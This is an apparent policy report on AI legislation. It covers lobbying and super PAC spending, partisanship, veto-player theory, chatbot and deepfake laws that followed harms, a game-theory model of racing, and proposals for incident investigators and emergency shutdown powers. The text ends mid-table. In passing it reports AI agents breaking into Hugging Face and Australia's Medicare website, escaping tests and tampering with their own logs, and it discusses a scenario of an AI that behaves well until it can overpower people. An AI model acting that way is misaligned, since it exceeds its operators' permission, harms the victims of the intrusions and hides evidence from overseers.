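In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that a small group with a lot at stake organises more easily than a large group whose members each have a little at stake. Political scientists have built many accounts of regulation on this idea, and it fits broad AI bills well. The supermarket in the hiring example knows what an impact assessment will cost and already belongs to a trade association. The rejected applicants don't know each other, and most don't know that software rejected them.

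Olson's argument also suggests that narrowing a bill may not help much. A frontier bill targets only a few companies, but they are rich, have a great deal at stake, and can coordinate easily.

OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. They have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. The older technology companies still spend more on lobbying. Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, according to Gold (2026) in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*. In the first half of the year, Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, compared with $3.53 million for Anthropic and $2.22 million for OpenAI, according to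 Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, citing the *Financial Times*.

Much more went into the midterm elections, mostly through super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited amounts if they don't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to Sataua (2026), in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*. (A larger figure of $250 million also circulates, but White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, attributes $170 million of that to the cryptocurrency industry.) The money came from two opposing networks:

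- Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national standard. Its main donors are the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna.
- Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million in donations from AI developers, executives and investors to super PACs and groups that don't disclose their donors. That total includes Anthropic's money, so it measures the industry's interest in politics rather than its opposition to regulation. The head of one safety group told Project On Government Oversight that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", but that isn't true of the campaign money, at least in the most expensive fight.

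In the June congressional primary in New York's 12th district, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The networks were more cautious after that. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*).

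Candidates who favour AI regulation did well in November, and one committee that backs them won all six of its races. But Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, think it is unclear how much AI affected the congressional results. The six wins also mean little unless we know how close the races were. White found that the crypto industry's main network had inflated its win rate by backing candidates who were going to win anyway.

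The timing limits how much campaign money can explain. Leading the Future launched in August 2025, after AIDA had died, Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, Virginia's governor had vetoed HB 2094, and Connecticut's House had twice declined to vote. Legislators may still have worried about future campaign spending, but ordinary lobbying by bankers, chambers of commerce and software associations explains these failures better. The broad state bills put most of their duties on businesses that sell or use AI tools for particular decisions, so the big AI developers were not the main opponents.

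### Fear of losing investment

Nearly every politician who stopped a broad bill mentioned jobs or investment. Youngkin, Lamont and Polis all did, and competitiveness was part of the EU's case for delay. In Pluribus News' *AI regulation faces mounting hurdles*, a software industry lobbyist said that officials feared economic harm if they moved too fast, and that opponents of regulation had grown bolder after the 2024 election.

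It's hard to know how much the fear of losing investment affects these decisions. It is a respectable reason for a governor to give for a decision that may have had other motives, and governments that passed AI laws had the same fear. California has more AI companies to lose than anywhere else, yet it passed SB 53. In Australia, Albanese treated the companies' need for land and energy as leverage over them. Denford and colleagues found fewer failed AI bills in states with stronger business environments, though a bill that hasn't failed may still be waiting in committee.

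The fear probably matters most when a small jurisdiction considers adopting strict rules alone. This would help explain why it was so prominent in Colorado and Connecticut, and why copying another state's law made New York's bill easier to sign.

### Party polarisation

Democrats introduced 173 state AI bills in 2025 and Republicans introduced 84, while only three were bipartisan, according to Brookings' *How different states are approaching AI*. In Congress, NOTUS's *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI* found that Democrats mostly want more guardrails while Republicans mostly favour leaving the industry alone.

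The parties were closer a few years ago. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff studied 2019 to 2022, when states considered more than 150 AI bills. They surveyed 129 legislators from 44 states around the start of 2022 and traced four enacted measures through committee hearings, testimony and votes.

In the survey, 65% of respondents thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. The parties did differ over methods, with 67% of Democrats choosing formal regulation compared with 38% of Republicans. Most Republicans preferred less formal oversight.

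The four histories suggest what brings out the difference:

- **Idaho, 2019:** A Republican's bill on software that assesses defendants before trial originally required proof that the software was free from bias. After a dispute over whether such bias existed, the sponsor reduced the bill to transparency, and it passed unanimously. A trade group for bail companies, whose business the software threatened, helped write it.
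- **Illinois, 2019 and 2021:** Both parties supported a law requiring employers to tell applicants when AI would analyse their video interviews. Two years later, some Republicans voted against an amendment that made certain employers report the race of applicants and hires.
- **Colorado, 2021:** A bill against discrimination by insurers' algorithms passed on a party-line vote. Insurance associations testified on one side and civil rights and consumer groups on the other.
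- **Colorado, 2022:** Limits on facial recognition by police and schools won some Republican votes. Six academics supported the bill, and the businesses and agencies that might use the technology did not unite against it.

The parties came together over transparency but divided over racial bias. Jacobson and colleagues also describe "subsystem shopping", in which a bill's supporters attach a new issue to whichever existing policy field suits them best. Supporters of Colorado's bill, for example, presented facial recognition as a matter for schools as well as the police.

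This is useful evidence about broad AI bills because the American ones were largely about algorithmic discrimination, the part of AI policy most likely to split the parties. They later became caught up in the conservative campaign against diversity programmes. Deepfake laws avoid that argument. But only about 2% of the legislators invited took part in the study, the survey preceded ChatGPT, and all four measures became law, so it can't show how often partisanship kills a bill.

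Polarisation doesn't explain the cases in the table very well. Democrats stopped Democratic bills in Connecticut and California, and a Republican wrote the first Texas draft. Polarisation fits Virginia better, and Congress better still. Republican states do regulate AI. According to the Consumer Federation of America (2025), states that Trump won in 2024 had 42% of the 1,065 AI bills active in 2025 but 62% of the 219 that governors signed, so about 30% of bills became law in those states and 13% elsewhere. The count covers all kinds of AI bill, so it doesn't imply that Republican states were more willing to pass strict ones.

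Party differences may matter more late in the legislative process. *The Bottleneck in AI Governance* (Khan, Akengin and colleagues) analysed 1,419 state bills from 2017 to 2026. It found that referral to a specialist committee was the main barrier to a floor vote, while agreement between the parties was decisive for enactment. Uncontroversial bills tend to attract both parties, which could explain some of the link between agreement and enactment.

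### The calendar

AIDA and the Thune–Klobuchar bill finally ran out of time, and the legislative calendar has slowed Brazil's bill. Lack of time is seldom the whole reason a bill stalls, because leaders find time for bills they care about. Deadlines can also help get a bill passed. Colorado's legislature passed its 2024 act on the last day of the session, and the EU got its postponement into force with six days to spare.

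A broad bill needs more hearings and bargaining than a narrow one, so it takes longer. Each extra year increases the chance that an election, a resignation or a crowded agenda will interrupt it.

### Veto players, interest groups and punctuated equilibrium

Several of these explanations depend on the preferences of the people who can block a bill. George Tsebelis's *Veto Players* (2002) builds a general theory on this. A veto player is a person or body whose agreement is needed to change policy, such as a legislative chamber, a president or a party in a coalition. Each one rejects any proposal it likes less than the status quo. Policy is harder to change when there are more veto players, when they want very different things, and when the members of each collective player agree among themselves.

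The strictness of AI rules can be placed on a scale from 0 (no rules) to 10. Suppose a legislature's ideal is 8, a governor's is 2, and each prefers whichever option is closer to its ideal. If there are no rules yet, the legislature will accept any bill, but the governor will only accept one below 4. The governor would therefore veto a bill at 7 and sign a later one at 3, which is roughly what happened with SB 1047 and SB 53.

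Adding a second chamber whose ideal is 5 changes nothing, because that chamber already prefers any bill the governor would sign to having no rules. Tsebelis calls this absorption, and it is why counting veto points gives poor predictions. Brazil and the EU have many veto points, but one governor or prime minister who wants no rules can do more to stop a bill than several chambers that want some. If the governor's ideal is 0, no bill passes, however carefully the sponsor drafts it. The FRONTIER Act may be in a similar position under Trump and Johnson.

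The theory works less well once a strict law has passed. With the status quo at 7, the same legislature should refuse any move towards the governor, so the law should stay as it is. But Colorado's legislature replaced its act, and the EU postponed its own rules. The lawsuit and the missing standards probably changed what everybody wanted, but the theory doesn't explain that change, which was the most important one.

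Interest-group accounts explain this better. Companies kept lobbying on Colorado's act when most voters weren't paying attention to it, and the EU's omnibus followed a public appeal from chief executives. These accounts also explain why Brazil's senators kept the copyright rule, because the artists it benefits are also organised. They explain Canada's case less well, because the government passed the Online News Act over the objections of Google and Meta while AIDA sat in committee.

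Punctuated equilibrium explains sudden movement best of the three. In 2026 Australia returned to legislation after AI's image and the venue had both changed, and American officials began controlling the release of frontier models without a new statute. The theory explains less well why a particular text fails in a particular month. It also doesn't fit South Korea well, because a ministry there kept bringing back its bill until a version passed.

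None of the three explanations fits Britain well. Labour had a large majority, a bill would have placed duties on few companies, and public concern about AI was growing. But ministers had other priorities, including good relations with Washington. Low priority also explains much of why Canada's bill failed.

### The cases that don't fit

The EU and South Korea show that breadth alone doesn't stop a law. Many companies and governments had reason to prefer one EU law to 27 national ones. South Korea's law offered legislators a trade and kept penalties very small. SB 1047 had a narrow scope but strict duties.

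The outcomes in the table follow strictness more closely than breadth. None of the ten strict proposals took full effect on schedule, whether they covered every employer or a handful of developers. South Korea's light act, SB 53 and Texas's HB 149 all did. But even a light bill needs leaders who want it. Strictness is also partly a result of the politics it is supposed to explain, since opponents are often the reason a law ends up light. And it is easier to label a bill strict or light once its outcome is known.

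Breadth still matters, and the best evidence comes from within the EU's act. Its demanding rules for general-purpose models started on time, but its high-risk duties did not. Both were part of the same text and faced the same institutions and lobbying climate, but the general-purpose rules had fewer targets.

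## Whether AI safety law waits for a focusing event

California, New York and Illinois passed frontier safety laws without a disaster. Most American laws on AI chatbots, and the main federal law on deepfakes, came after identifiable people were hurt. The laws that followed a harm are often stricter, but they cover little beyond that kind of harm.

### Which laws followed an event

The table sorts the main laws meant to prevent harm from AI by what preceded each one. It leaves out dozens of state laws on deepfakes.

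| Law | Enacted | What came first |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea, ban on possessing sexual deepfakes | 2024 | Scandal over fake images of schoolgirls |
| US, Take It Down Act | May 2025 | Deepfakes of teenage girls |
| California, SB 243 on chatbots | October 2025 | Suicides of two teenagers |
| Ten other states, chatbot laws | By June 2026 | The same deaths and others like them |
| EU, ban on "nudification" apps | July 2026 | Fake sexual images made with Grok |
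| California, second chatbot law | September 2026 | The same deaths, and a vetoed bill |
| New York, second chatbot law | October 2026 | The same deaths and others like them |
| EU, AI Act | 2024 | No harm, though ChatGPT's launch changed the text |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 2024 | No single event |
| Texas, HB 149, and Colorado, SB 26-189 | 2025 and 2026 | No single event |
| California, New York and Illinois, frontier laws | 2025–26 | A vetoed bill, but no harm |

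Sixteen of these laws followed harm to known victims and seven did not. But those 16 involve only two kinds of harm, fake sexual images and chatbots that mishandled vulnerable teenagers, and many of the states copied each other. By June 2026, 11 states had chatbot laws with the same basic structure, according to Eichen and Leong (2026). The three frontier laws also all derive from SB 1047. There are too few independent cases to estimate how much an event raises the odds of a law.

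A local death may help a chatbot law pass, but most states with such a law passed it without one. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) lists suicides linked to chatbots in Colorado, California, Georgia and Texas, and there was another well-known case in Florida. Three of those five states had a chatbot law by June, compared with eight of the other 45. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in 16, and the list of deaths is surely incomplete.

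### The chatbot laws

In 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after forming a romantic attachment to a chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that made it. Steve Padilla, a Democratic state senator in California, introduced SB 243 in January 2025, and Garcia testified for it at several hearings. In April Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, also died by suicide. His death became widely known in August through his parents' lawsuit, which alleges that ChatGPT coached him. Padilla wrote to every state legislator about it, and the bill passed in September by votes of 59–1 and 33–3, according to *First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law*, from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla.

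In Birkland's terms, the focusing event was the lawsuit over Raine's death more than the death itself, because the public and most legislators learned of the case at the same time through the lawsuit. The bill was about seven months old by then. Setzer's death helps explain why the bill was introduced, and Raine's may explain why so few legislators voted against it.

SB 243 requires companies to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. If the company knows a user is a minor, the chatbot must also remind the user every three hours that it is not human and that they should take a break. Newsom signed it but vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have kept minors from using companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or violence. As with SB 1047, he promised to work on another bill.

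That bill became SB 1119, or "Adam's Law". OpenAI and the children's group Common Sense Media had first tried to put their own chatbot rules to California's voters. They dropped the plan after other child safety groups objected, and legislators built on the proposal's framework. The bill passed by 39–0 and 64–4, and Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026 with OpenAI's support (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). A coalition of trade associations had opposed the July version unless legislators changed it.

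Companies will have to assess the risks to children before they release a new chatbot, submit to independent audits, and tell a parent if there is a credible threat of imminent self-harm. Families can sue over some violations, according to the Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *A Victory for Children*. So California requires outside audits of chatbots that children use, but not of frontier models that might cause a catastrophe. This supports the view Mengesha reported, that strict rules come only after a harmful incident. The deaths aren't the only reason for the strict rules, though, because few legislators ever want to vote against protecting children.

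New York went further in one respect. Its new law bans a dozen "unsafe" features for users under 18, including flattery and claims to have emotions, and a court could order a company to shut down its chatbot. Hochul signed it on 28 October, during an election campaign and amid warnings that AI could threaten human survival, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). The chatbot bill was the one ready to sign, although it addressed a very different risk from the one in those warnings.

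### The Take It Down Act

Elliston Berry was 14 when someone made a sexual deepfake of her, and Snapchat left it up for nearly a year. Senator Ted Cruz said that a visit from Berry and her mother inspired the Take It Down Act (Fortune, 2025). A visit to a senator's office is not a focusing event, because it alerts one politician and not the public, but this one gave Cruz a specific failure to fix. The act's 48-hour deadline for removing such images addresses Berry's complaint almost exactly.

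The Take It Down Act still needed two attempts, because it stalled in late 2024 after passing the Senate. The Senate passed it again in February 2025, Melania Trump lobbied for it in March, and the House approved it 409–2, according to FOX 13 News' *Pres. Trump signs 'Take It Down Act' bill*.

The DEFIANCE Act, a related bill that would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue, usually for $150,000, passed the Senate in January 2026, soon after the Grok scandal, but the House has not voted on it, according to Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* (2026). The two bills address much the same harm and victims, so neither factor can explain why Congress has passed only the Take It Down Act.

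### Do events produce laws that cover only the harm people saw?

AI safety laws mostly follow focusing events, and the chatbot laws match even the age of the best-known victims. The California committee's list includes a 23-year-old in Texas, but Adam's Law protects only children, and adults must rely on the weaker SB 243. The committee also cites company data suggesting that about 560,000 ChatGPT users a week may show signs of psychosis or mania. No single case of that kind has become as well known as Raine's death, and no law on the scale of Adam's Law addresses the problem. None of the chatbot laws would have applied to the AI agents that attacked Hugging Face.

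A law can still cover more than the case that prompted it. Adam's Law also restricts advertising to children and the use of their data, neither of which was central to Raine's death. The deaths also did not stop California from legislating on other dangers. The legislature passed SB 53 in the same session as SB 243, and Newsom signed it two weeks earlier. But SB 53 demanded much less than SB 243, and the dangers it addressed had not killed anyone.

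Laws written in response to a scandal may also be badly drafted. Minnesota banned "nudification" technology in 2026, and xAI sued to block the law that July. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, argues that legislators rushed to address a real problem and wrote a ban so broad that it violates free speech. If the court agrees, victims will lose both the law's protection and the time spent on it.

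### Deaths, launches, leaks and near misses

AI has produced several kinds of alarming event, and they have not had the same effect.

| Kind of event | Examples | What followed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm with victims | Raine's death | Strict chatbot laws | The law may cover only that harm |
| Show of capability | ChatGPT in 2022, Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 | EU rules on general-purpose models, US executive action | Many people see an opportunity |
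| Leak or whistleblower | Meta's internal chatbot documents in 2025, Coxon's resignation in 2026 | More attention to SB 243, Senate talks that stalled | Critics question the motives |
| Near miss | OpenAI agents' attacks on Hugging Face and Australia's Medicare website in 2026 | No new federal law in the US, plans for a regulator in Australia | Officials may not count it as an incident |

Near misses are weak focusing events partly because of how AI incidents are officially defined. Most official definitions, including those of the OECD and the EU's AI Act, require actual harm, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026). An AI agent that escapes but hurts nobody may therefore never appear in the figures legislators see. Aviation regulators, by contrast, routinely collect reports of near collisions.

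Product launches are the oddest case, because the company plans them and usually nobody is hurt. Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues (2025), in *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence*, treat the launch of ChatGPT as a focusing event. They analysed 3.8 million tweets by 1.6 million users in 117 countries, from the launch on 30 November 2022 to 1 February 2023. People in technical jobs such as programming tended to join the discussion early and be positive, while people whose jobs centred on writing tended to join later and be more sceptical.

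The discussion grew more critical over those two months, mainly because sceptics joined it. Most early enthusiasts did not change their minds. If other AI events work this way, the first week's reaction is a poor predictor of wider public opinion, and an event may bring in new people more than it changes the minds of those already arguing.

The study shows that a launch can draw huge attention, but it doesn't measure any effect on law. Twitter users are also an unusual group, and Rauchfleisch and colleagues use "focusing event" more loosely than Birkland does.

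### The dispute over warning shots

People who work on AI risk disagree about whether a serious but survivable accident would help. Nate Soares, who led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2022 that it would change little, citing the response to Covid-19. In early 2021 he had urged people worried about catastrophic risks to treat pandemic policy as practice for AI policy. The pandemic had killed millions of people, yet governments kept funding "gain-of-function" research, which can make viruses more dangerous. Only a small group of scientists had a strong interest in that work, whereas AI has enormous commercial interests behind it and the case that it is dangerous is more abstract. If governments could not manage this easier problem after a disaster, Soares saw little reason to expect them to manage AI.

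Critics replied that one case is too little evidence. Governments spent heavily to fix the Year 2000 computer bug and to track asteroids before either had caused a disaster. A defender of Soares could answer that controlling advanced AI is harder than any of these problems, so a merely decent response would not be enough.

A bigger problem with the Covid comparison is that nobody has established that a laboratory caused the pandemic, so it was never a clear warning about gain-of-function research. Governments responded to the visible harm on a vast scale, closing schools and borders and paying for vaccines within a year. They did much less to prevent the next pandemic. Congress, for example, dropped most of a proposed $30 billion for preparedness. Covid therefore fits the pattern of the chatbot laws better than it fits the claim that disasters change nothing.

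Events since 2022 also weaken Soares's example. In May 2025 President Trump ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China and paused it elsewhere until officials wrote a new policy. These restrictions took five years and a change of president, and they owed a lot to Republicans' belief that the virus had leaked from a laboratory. A warning can evidently take effect late, through people other than those who first tried to use it.

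Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, raises a different objection. She argues that people learn from a disaster only if they already have some idea of what it would mean, can recognise it quickly and know what to do next. Suppose an AI system that runs intensive-care equipment lets thousands of patients die. One hospital blames a power cut and another a software update. By the time investigators find the real cause, most people have settled on an explanation or stopped paying attention. On this view, campaigners have to do the same slow work of persuasion whether or not a disaster is coming.

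The chatbot deaths suggest a limit to Elmore's argument. Legislators didn't need a theory of AI to understand a grieving parent and a transcript, and they already saw social media as a danger to children. Her argument is stronger for warnings about AI systems escaping control, because legislators have no similarly familiar danger to compare them to.

Others expect accidents to open policy windows that prepared advocates can use. Legislators who won't act on a forecast may act after a failure. But such a window could also help those who want faster AI development. After the Soviet Union frightened Americans by launching the Sputnik satellite in 1957, Congress funded science and education to catch up. An AI accident in China, or a Chinese model that suddenly outperformed American ones, could likewise persuade Congress to speed up AI development.

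The incidents of 2026 partly support each side. Congress passed no frontier law after its September alarm, as Soares would have expected. Australia was already planning a bill, and it added frontier safety duties to its plans after the Medicare breach. No country that lacked a plan beforehand has yet passed a strict frontier law in response to an AI accident.

### A model in which alarm does not slow the race

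Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that a warning shot would not scare AI developers into slowing down on their own. In Tan's model, two players, such as the United States and China, race to deploy artificial general intelligence (AI that can do all the intellectual work people do). The first to deploy wins nearly everything if the AI is safe, but both suffer the same catastrophe if it is not.

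Let *V* be the value of the prize, π the chance that the AI is safe, *D* the cost of a catastrophe to each player, *I* the cost of deployment, and *S* the share of the prize that goes to the player who comes second. The expected payoffs are:

- Deploying first: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- Coming second: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

The catastrophe term, *D*, is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares them. Deploying first is better whenever *V* is greater than *I*/((1 − 2*S*)π), however severe the catastrophe would be.

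For example, take *V* = 10, π = 0.8, *I* = 1 and *S* = 0. Then suppose a warning shot convinces both players that a catastrophe would cause a loss of 200 instead of 100.

| Outcome for one player | *D* = 100 | *D* = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Deploys first | −13 | −33 |
| Rival deploys first | −20 | −40 |
| Nobody deploys | 0 | 0 |

Deploying first is better than coming second by 7 in both columns, so the warning doesn't change that choice. But the warning can speed up the race if each player thinks its own safety work is better than its rival's. If a player puts its own chance of safe deployment at 80% and the rival's at 70%, the warning raises the advantage of going first from 17 to 27. Tan points out that several heads of AI companies have justified racing in roughly these terms.

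The third row is the weak point. Both players would prefer that nobody deployed, and a player who expected the rival to hold back would hold back too. Tan leaves mutual restraint out of the comparison because the race is already under way and each side assumes the other will accelerate. Tan also cites a RAND study that models the choice before a race starts and finds that restraint can be stable if the danger is great enough. The two analyses therefore differ in what they assume each side expects of the other. A public accident that visibly frightened both governments could change those expectations, and then the size of *D* would matter a great deal.

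An accident would probably also change π. If AI agents keep escaping from tests, developers learn both that failure would be harmful and that it is more likely than they thought. In the example, the advantage of going first disappears if both players think the chance of safe deployment is only 10%. That would be a drastic change of mind, so this objection is weaker than the one about mutual restraint.

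The assumption that the winner takes nearly everything is also debatable, since rival AI companies have stayed close behind one another for years. But even if second place gets a 40% share, going first is still better in the example. Tan finds that when *D* is 100, second place must get nearly half for the players to choose what a planner acting for both of them would choose.

In Tan's analysis, a warning shot can still work if it leads governments to change the payoffs, for instance by making a developer post money that it forfeits if it deploys without a safety certificate. This liability does not cancel out in the formula because it counts against only the player who deploys first. In the example, a liability of 35 would remove the advantage of going first, but matching the planner's choice would require 200. Tan accepts that no company could post that much, which is twice the cost of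 a global catastrophe, but a smaller liability would still help.

The chatbot cases fit this part of the model well. OpenAI announced parental controls after Raine's parents sued, and Character.AI barred users under 18 after several lawsuits. The legal costs and bad publicity fell on the company that was sued, not on its rivals. In the model, fear alone does not slow anyone down after an accident, which is a reason to want law at that point.

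### Why the first large AI accident may teach little

Investigators can usually work out what happened in a plane crash from the wreckage, but an AI accident may leave logs that only the developer holds. OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach for weeks before it told the Australian government, and a company might keep a more embarrassing incident private for longer. Developers may also miss some incidents, particularly if an agent tampers with its own records, as the agents in the Hugging Face attack did.

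Even a well-documented accident can look like a case of misuse. The California committee notes that the suspect in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University exchanged more than 200 messages with ChatGPT before and during the attack. Florida's attorney general opened an investigation into OpenAI, but most people will reasonably hold the shooter responsible. After Tumbler Ridge, too, much of the political response concerned social media. If criminals used AI agents to shut down a power grid, the obvious remedies would be prosecutions and better computer security. Those might be the right remedies, but they would do little about a model that acts against everyone's instructions, including its user's.

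The worst possibility is that the first accident large enough to change the law is also too large to recover from. How likely this is depends on how accidents vary in size. Suppose the number of AI accidents that kill more than *x* people falls in proportion to 1/√*x*. Then only one in 1,000 of the accidents that kill more than 1,000 people would kill more than a billion, so governments would almost certainly see a survivable accident first.

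That calculation assumes that AI causes accidents of every size. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes a system that behaves well while it is weak, because it would lose a fight, and turns on people only once it can win. If dangerous systems are like that, there would be no medium-sized accidents. The agents of 2026, however, broke into other people's systems clumsily enough to be caught, which makes survivable warnings look more likely than many early writers on AI risk assumed. This is weaker evidence about later systems, which may be better at judging when they can avoid being caught.

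## What can be prepared before a policy window opens

Laws that pass soon after an alarm usually come from bills that legislators have already worked on. In September 2026, reports of momentum behind a US Senate bill on AI safety gave way in six days to reports that its chance was almost gone. The negotiators had no agreed text and could hardly have written one in that time. In the House, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan had needed seven weeks just to turn their June draft into the FRONTIER Act.

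| Alarm | Time to the result | What existed beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Felca's video on child exploitation, Brazil, 2025 | Two weeks to a vote in the Chamber | A bill the Senate had passed |
| Uvalde shooting, 2022 | 32 days to a law | No agreed text |
| WorldCom accounting fraud, 2002 | 35 days to a law | A bill that a Senate committee had approved a week earlier |
| Thalidomide, 1962 | 87 days to a law | A bill already in the Senate |
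| Exxon Valdez, 1989 | About 17 months to a law | Fourteen years of failed bills |

Uvalde is the exception, but the senators there settled for a narrow package and could put money into programmes that some states already ran.

A simple model shows how much a head start matters. Suppose a window lasts three months on average and is equally likely to close on any day while it is open. The chance that it is still open after *t* months is then e^(−*t*/3). A bill that needs two more weeks of work has an 86% chance of being ready in time, one that needs seven weeks has 58%, and one that needs a year has 2%. Drafting speeds up when people are frightened, and a second accident can reopen a window, so the last figure is probably too low.

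### Bill text that can pass in parts

A usable draft specifies the agency in charge, definitions, penalties and funding source. It also helps if the likely objectors have read it. Sponsors can then divide the draft so each part works alone, with its own definitions and enforcement. For frontier AI, one part might cover incident reports and record-keeping, another audits, and another emergency powers. If senators reject audits in the week after an accident, they can still pass the reporting rules without rewriting them.

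The FRONTIER Act came about partly this way, when its sponsors separated the frontier rules from the rest of the June draft. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, guesses that the dropped sections were included to win votes. California has gone further and passed some parts separately. Newsom recently signed one bill that creates independent verification organisations and another that sets up a state registry of AI auditors, according to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*.

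Dividing a bill makes its unpopular parts harder to pass, because the popular parts can pass without them. Companies want preemption of state laws far more than they want audits. If a federal draft allowed preemption to pass separately, safety advocates would lose the main thing they can trade. Sponsors therefore need to decide in advance which parts must stay together.

### Incident reports and an independent investigator

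After an accident, legislators need to know what went wrong while they are still paying attention. In American aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes, but it cannot write rules or fine anyone. Congress separated it completely from the Department of Transportation in the 1970s because the department's own rules might have contributed to a crash. Courts may not admit the board's reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, which gives airlines and manufacturers less reason to obstruct its investigations.

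An AI investigator could work on similar lines:

1. Within a day or so of discovering a serious incident, the developer notifies the investigator and freezes the logs, the version of the model and the software environment it was running in.
2. The investigator collects the victim's own records, in case the agent has tampered with the developer's.
3. Its staff rerun the agent in a sealed copy of the environment.
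4. It publishes the basic facts within a month and its findings on causes later.

The deadline for the preliminary report matters most for legislation. The aviation board usually publishes a preliminary report within about 30 days, but a final report often takes one to two years, and most policy windows have closed by then. AI investigators might be quicker because they can rerun the software. However, models behave partly at random, so an agent that broke into a website once may not do it again when investigators rerun it.

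An investigator's independence from government matters too. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a statement to Parliament by Britain's AI minister in September 2026, listed incidents in which agents had gone beyond what their operators intended. OpenAI and Anthropic had reported some of them, and the government's own AI Security Institute had reported others. The institute has the expertise to investigate such incidents, but it could not credibly investigate its own.

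An investigator also needs a basis in statute. The executive branch can set one up quickly without legislation, but a new administration can end it just as quickly. In 2022 the executive branch set up a Cyber Safety Review Board, partly modelled on the aviation board, but gave it no power to compel evidence. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members while they were examining Chinese intrusions into American phone networks.

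Fines can undermine reporting. American pilots who promptly report an unintentional breach of the rules usually escape a penalty, and their reports help find hazards before anyone is killed. The updated FRONTIER Act would add civil penalties for near misses, according to Bureau of AI. Those penalties would support reporting if they punished companies for hiding a near miss, but punishing the near miss itself would give companies a reason not to look for one.

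### Standby powers and their triggers

A standby power is an emergency power that a legislature grants in advance, for use only under stated conditions. In a report on AI security incidents, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, warned that British ministers lacked such powers. TIME reported that the think tank wanted ministers to be able to make companies share information and restrict public access to a model during an emergency. Burges Salmon's *Preparing for AI emergencies* adds that the think tank based its framework on Britain's approach to biological security and proposed regular exercises with the leading AI companies.

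Several American and British proposals followed in 2026. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Lieu and Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down a model (POLITICO, *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms*, 2026). The department would first have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence (*House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). The bill would also make companies preserve records (TechRepublic, *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*). In Britain, a group of MPs proposed letting the government close data centres (Computer Weekly, *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*). Operators would have had to hold emergency exercises and could have challenged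 an order in the High Court (TechRound).

| Proposal | Stated trigger | Last known position |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, US House | Imminent catastrophic risk | No vote; updated in November |
| AI Kill Switch Act, US House | Possible "catastrophic harm" | No vote |
| SAFE AI Act, US House | "Serious and immediate danger" | Outline, released in November |
| California's recommendations | An "emergency" | The governor-elect plans to work on them from January |
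| British MPs' amendment | "Catastrophic risk" to life, essential services or national security | Government rejected a kill switch in September |

Bureau of AI objects that phrases such as "serious and immediate danger" are judgments, not measurements, so whoever holds the power must work out what they mean under pressure. A more specific trigger might read:

> The minister may suspend an AI model for up to seven days if two conditions hold. First, there is evidence that the model entered a computer system without the owner's permission and without anyone instructing it to. Second, the minister has asked the developer to prove that it has stopped every copy involved, and 12 hours have passed without proof. Only a judge may extend the suspension.

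Suppose a bank hires a security firm to test its network by attacking it with an AI agent. The agent wanders into a supplier's system, and the supplier, which never agreed to the test, reports a break-in. The agent stopped hours ago, but the developer has thousands of customers and cannot tell by the deadline which copy was responsible. The minister could legally suspend the model everywhere, including in hospitals that use it to read scans. For a false alarm like this, a smaller first step may be better, such as making the developer cut off all agents from the supplier's network while it searches.

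The trigger also misses real incidents. The Australian government learned of the Medicare breach about three months after it happened. By then the run was long over and OpenAI could presumably have proved that it had stopped, so the second condition would not have been met and the minister could not have used the shutdown power. A duty to report promptly would have been far more useful. Without one, a shutdown power depends on the developer or the victim choosing to report the incident.

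Making the wording looser or stricter can't remove the trade-off. Suppose officials review 1,000 incidents a year, and five involve an AI system that is really out of control.

| | Loose trigger | Strict trigger |
|---|---|---|
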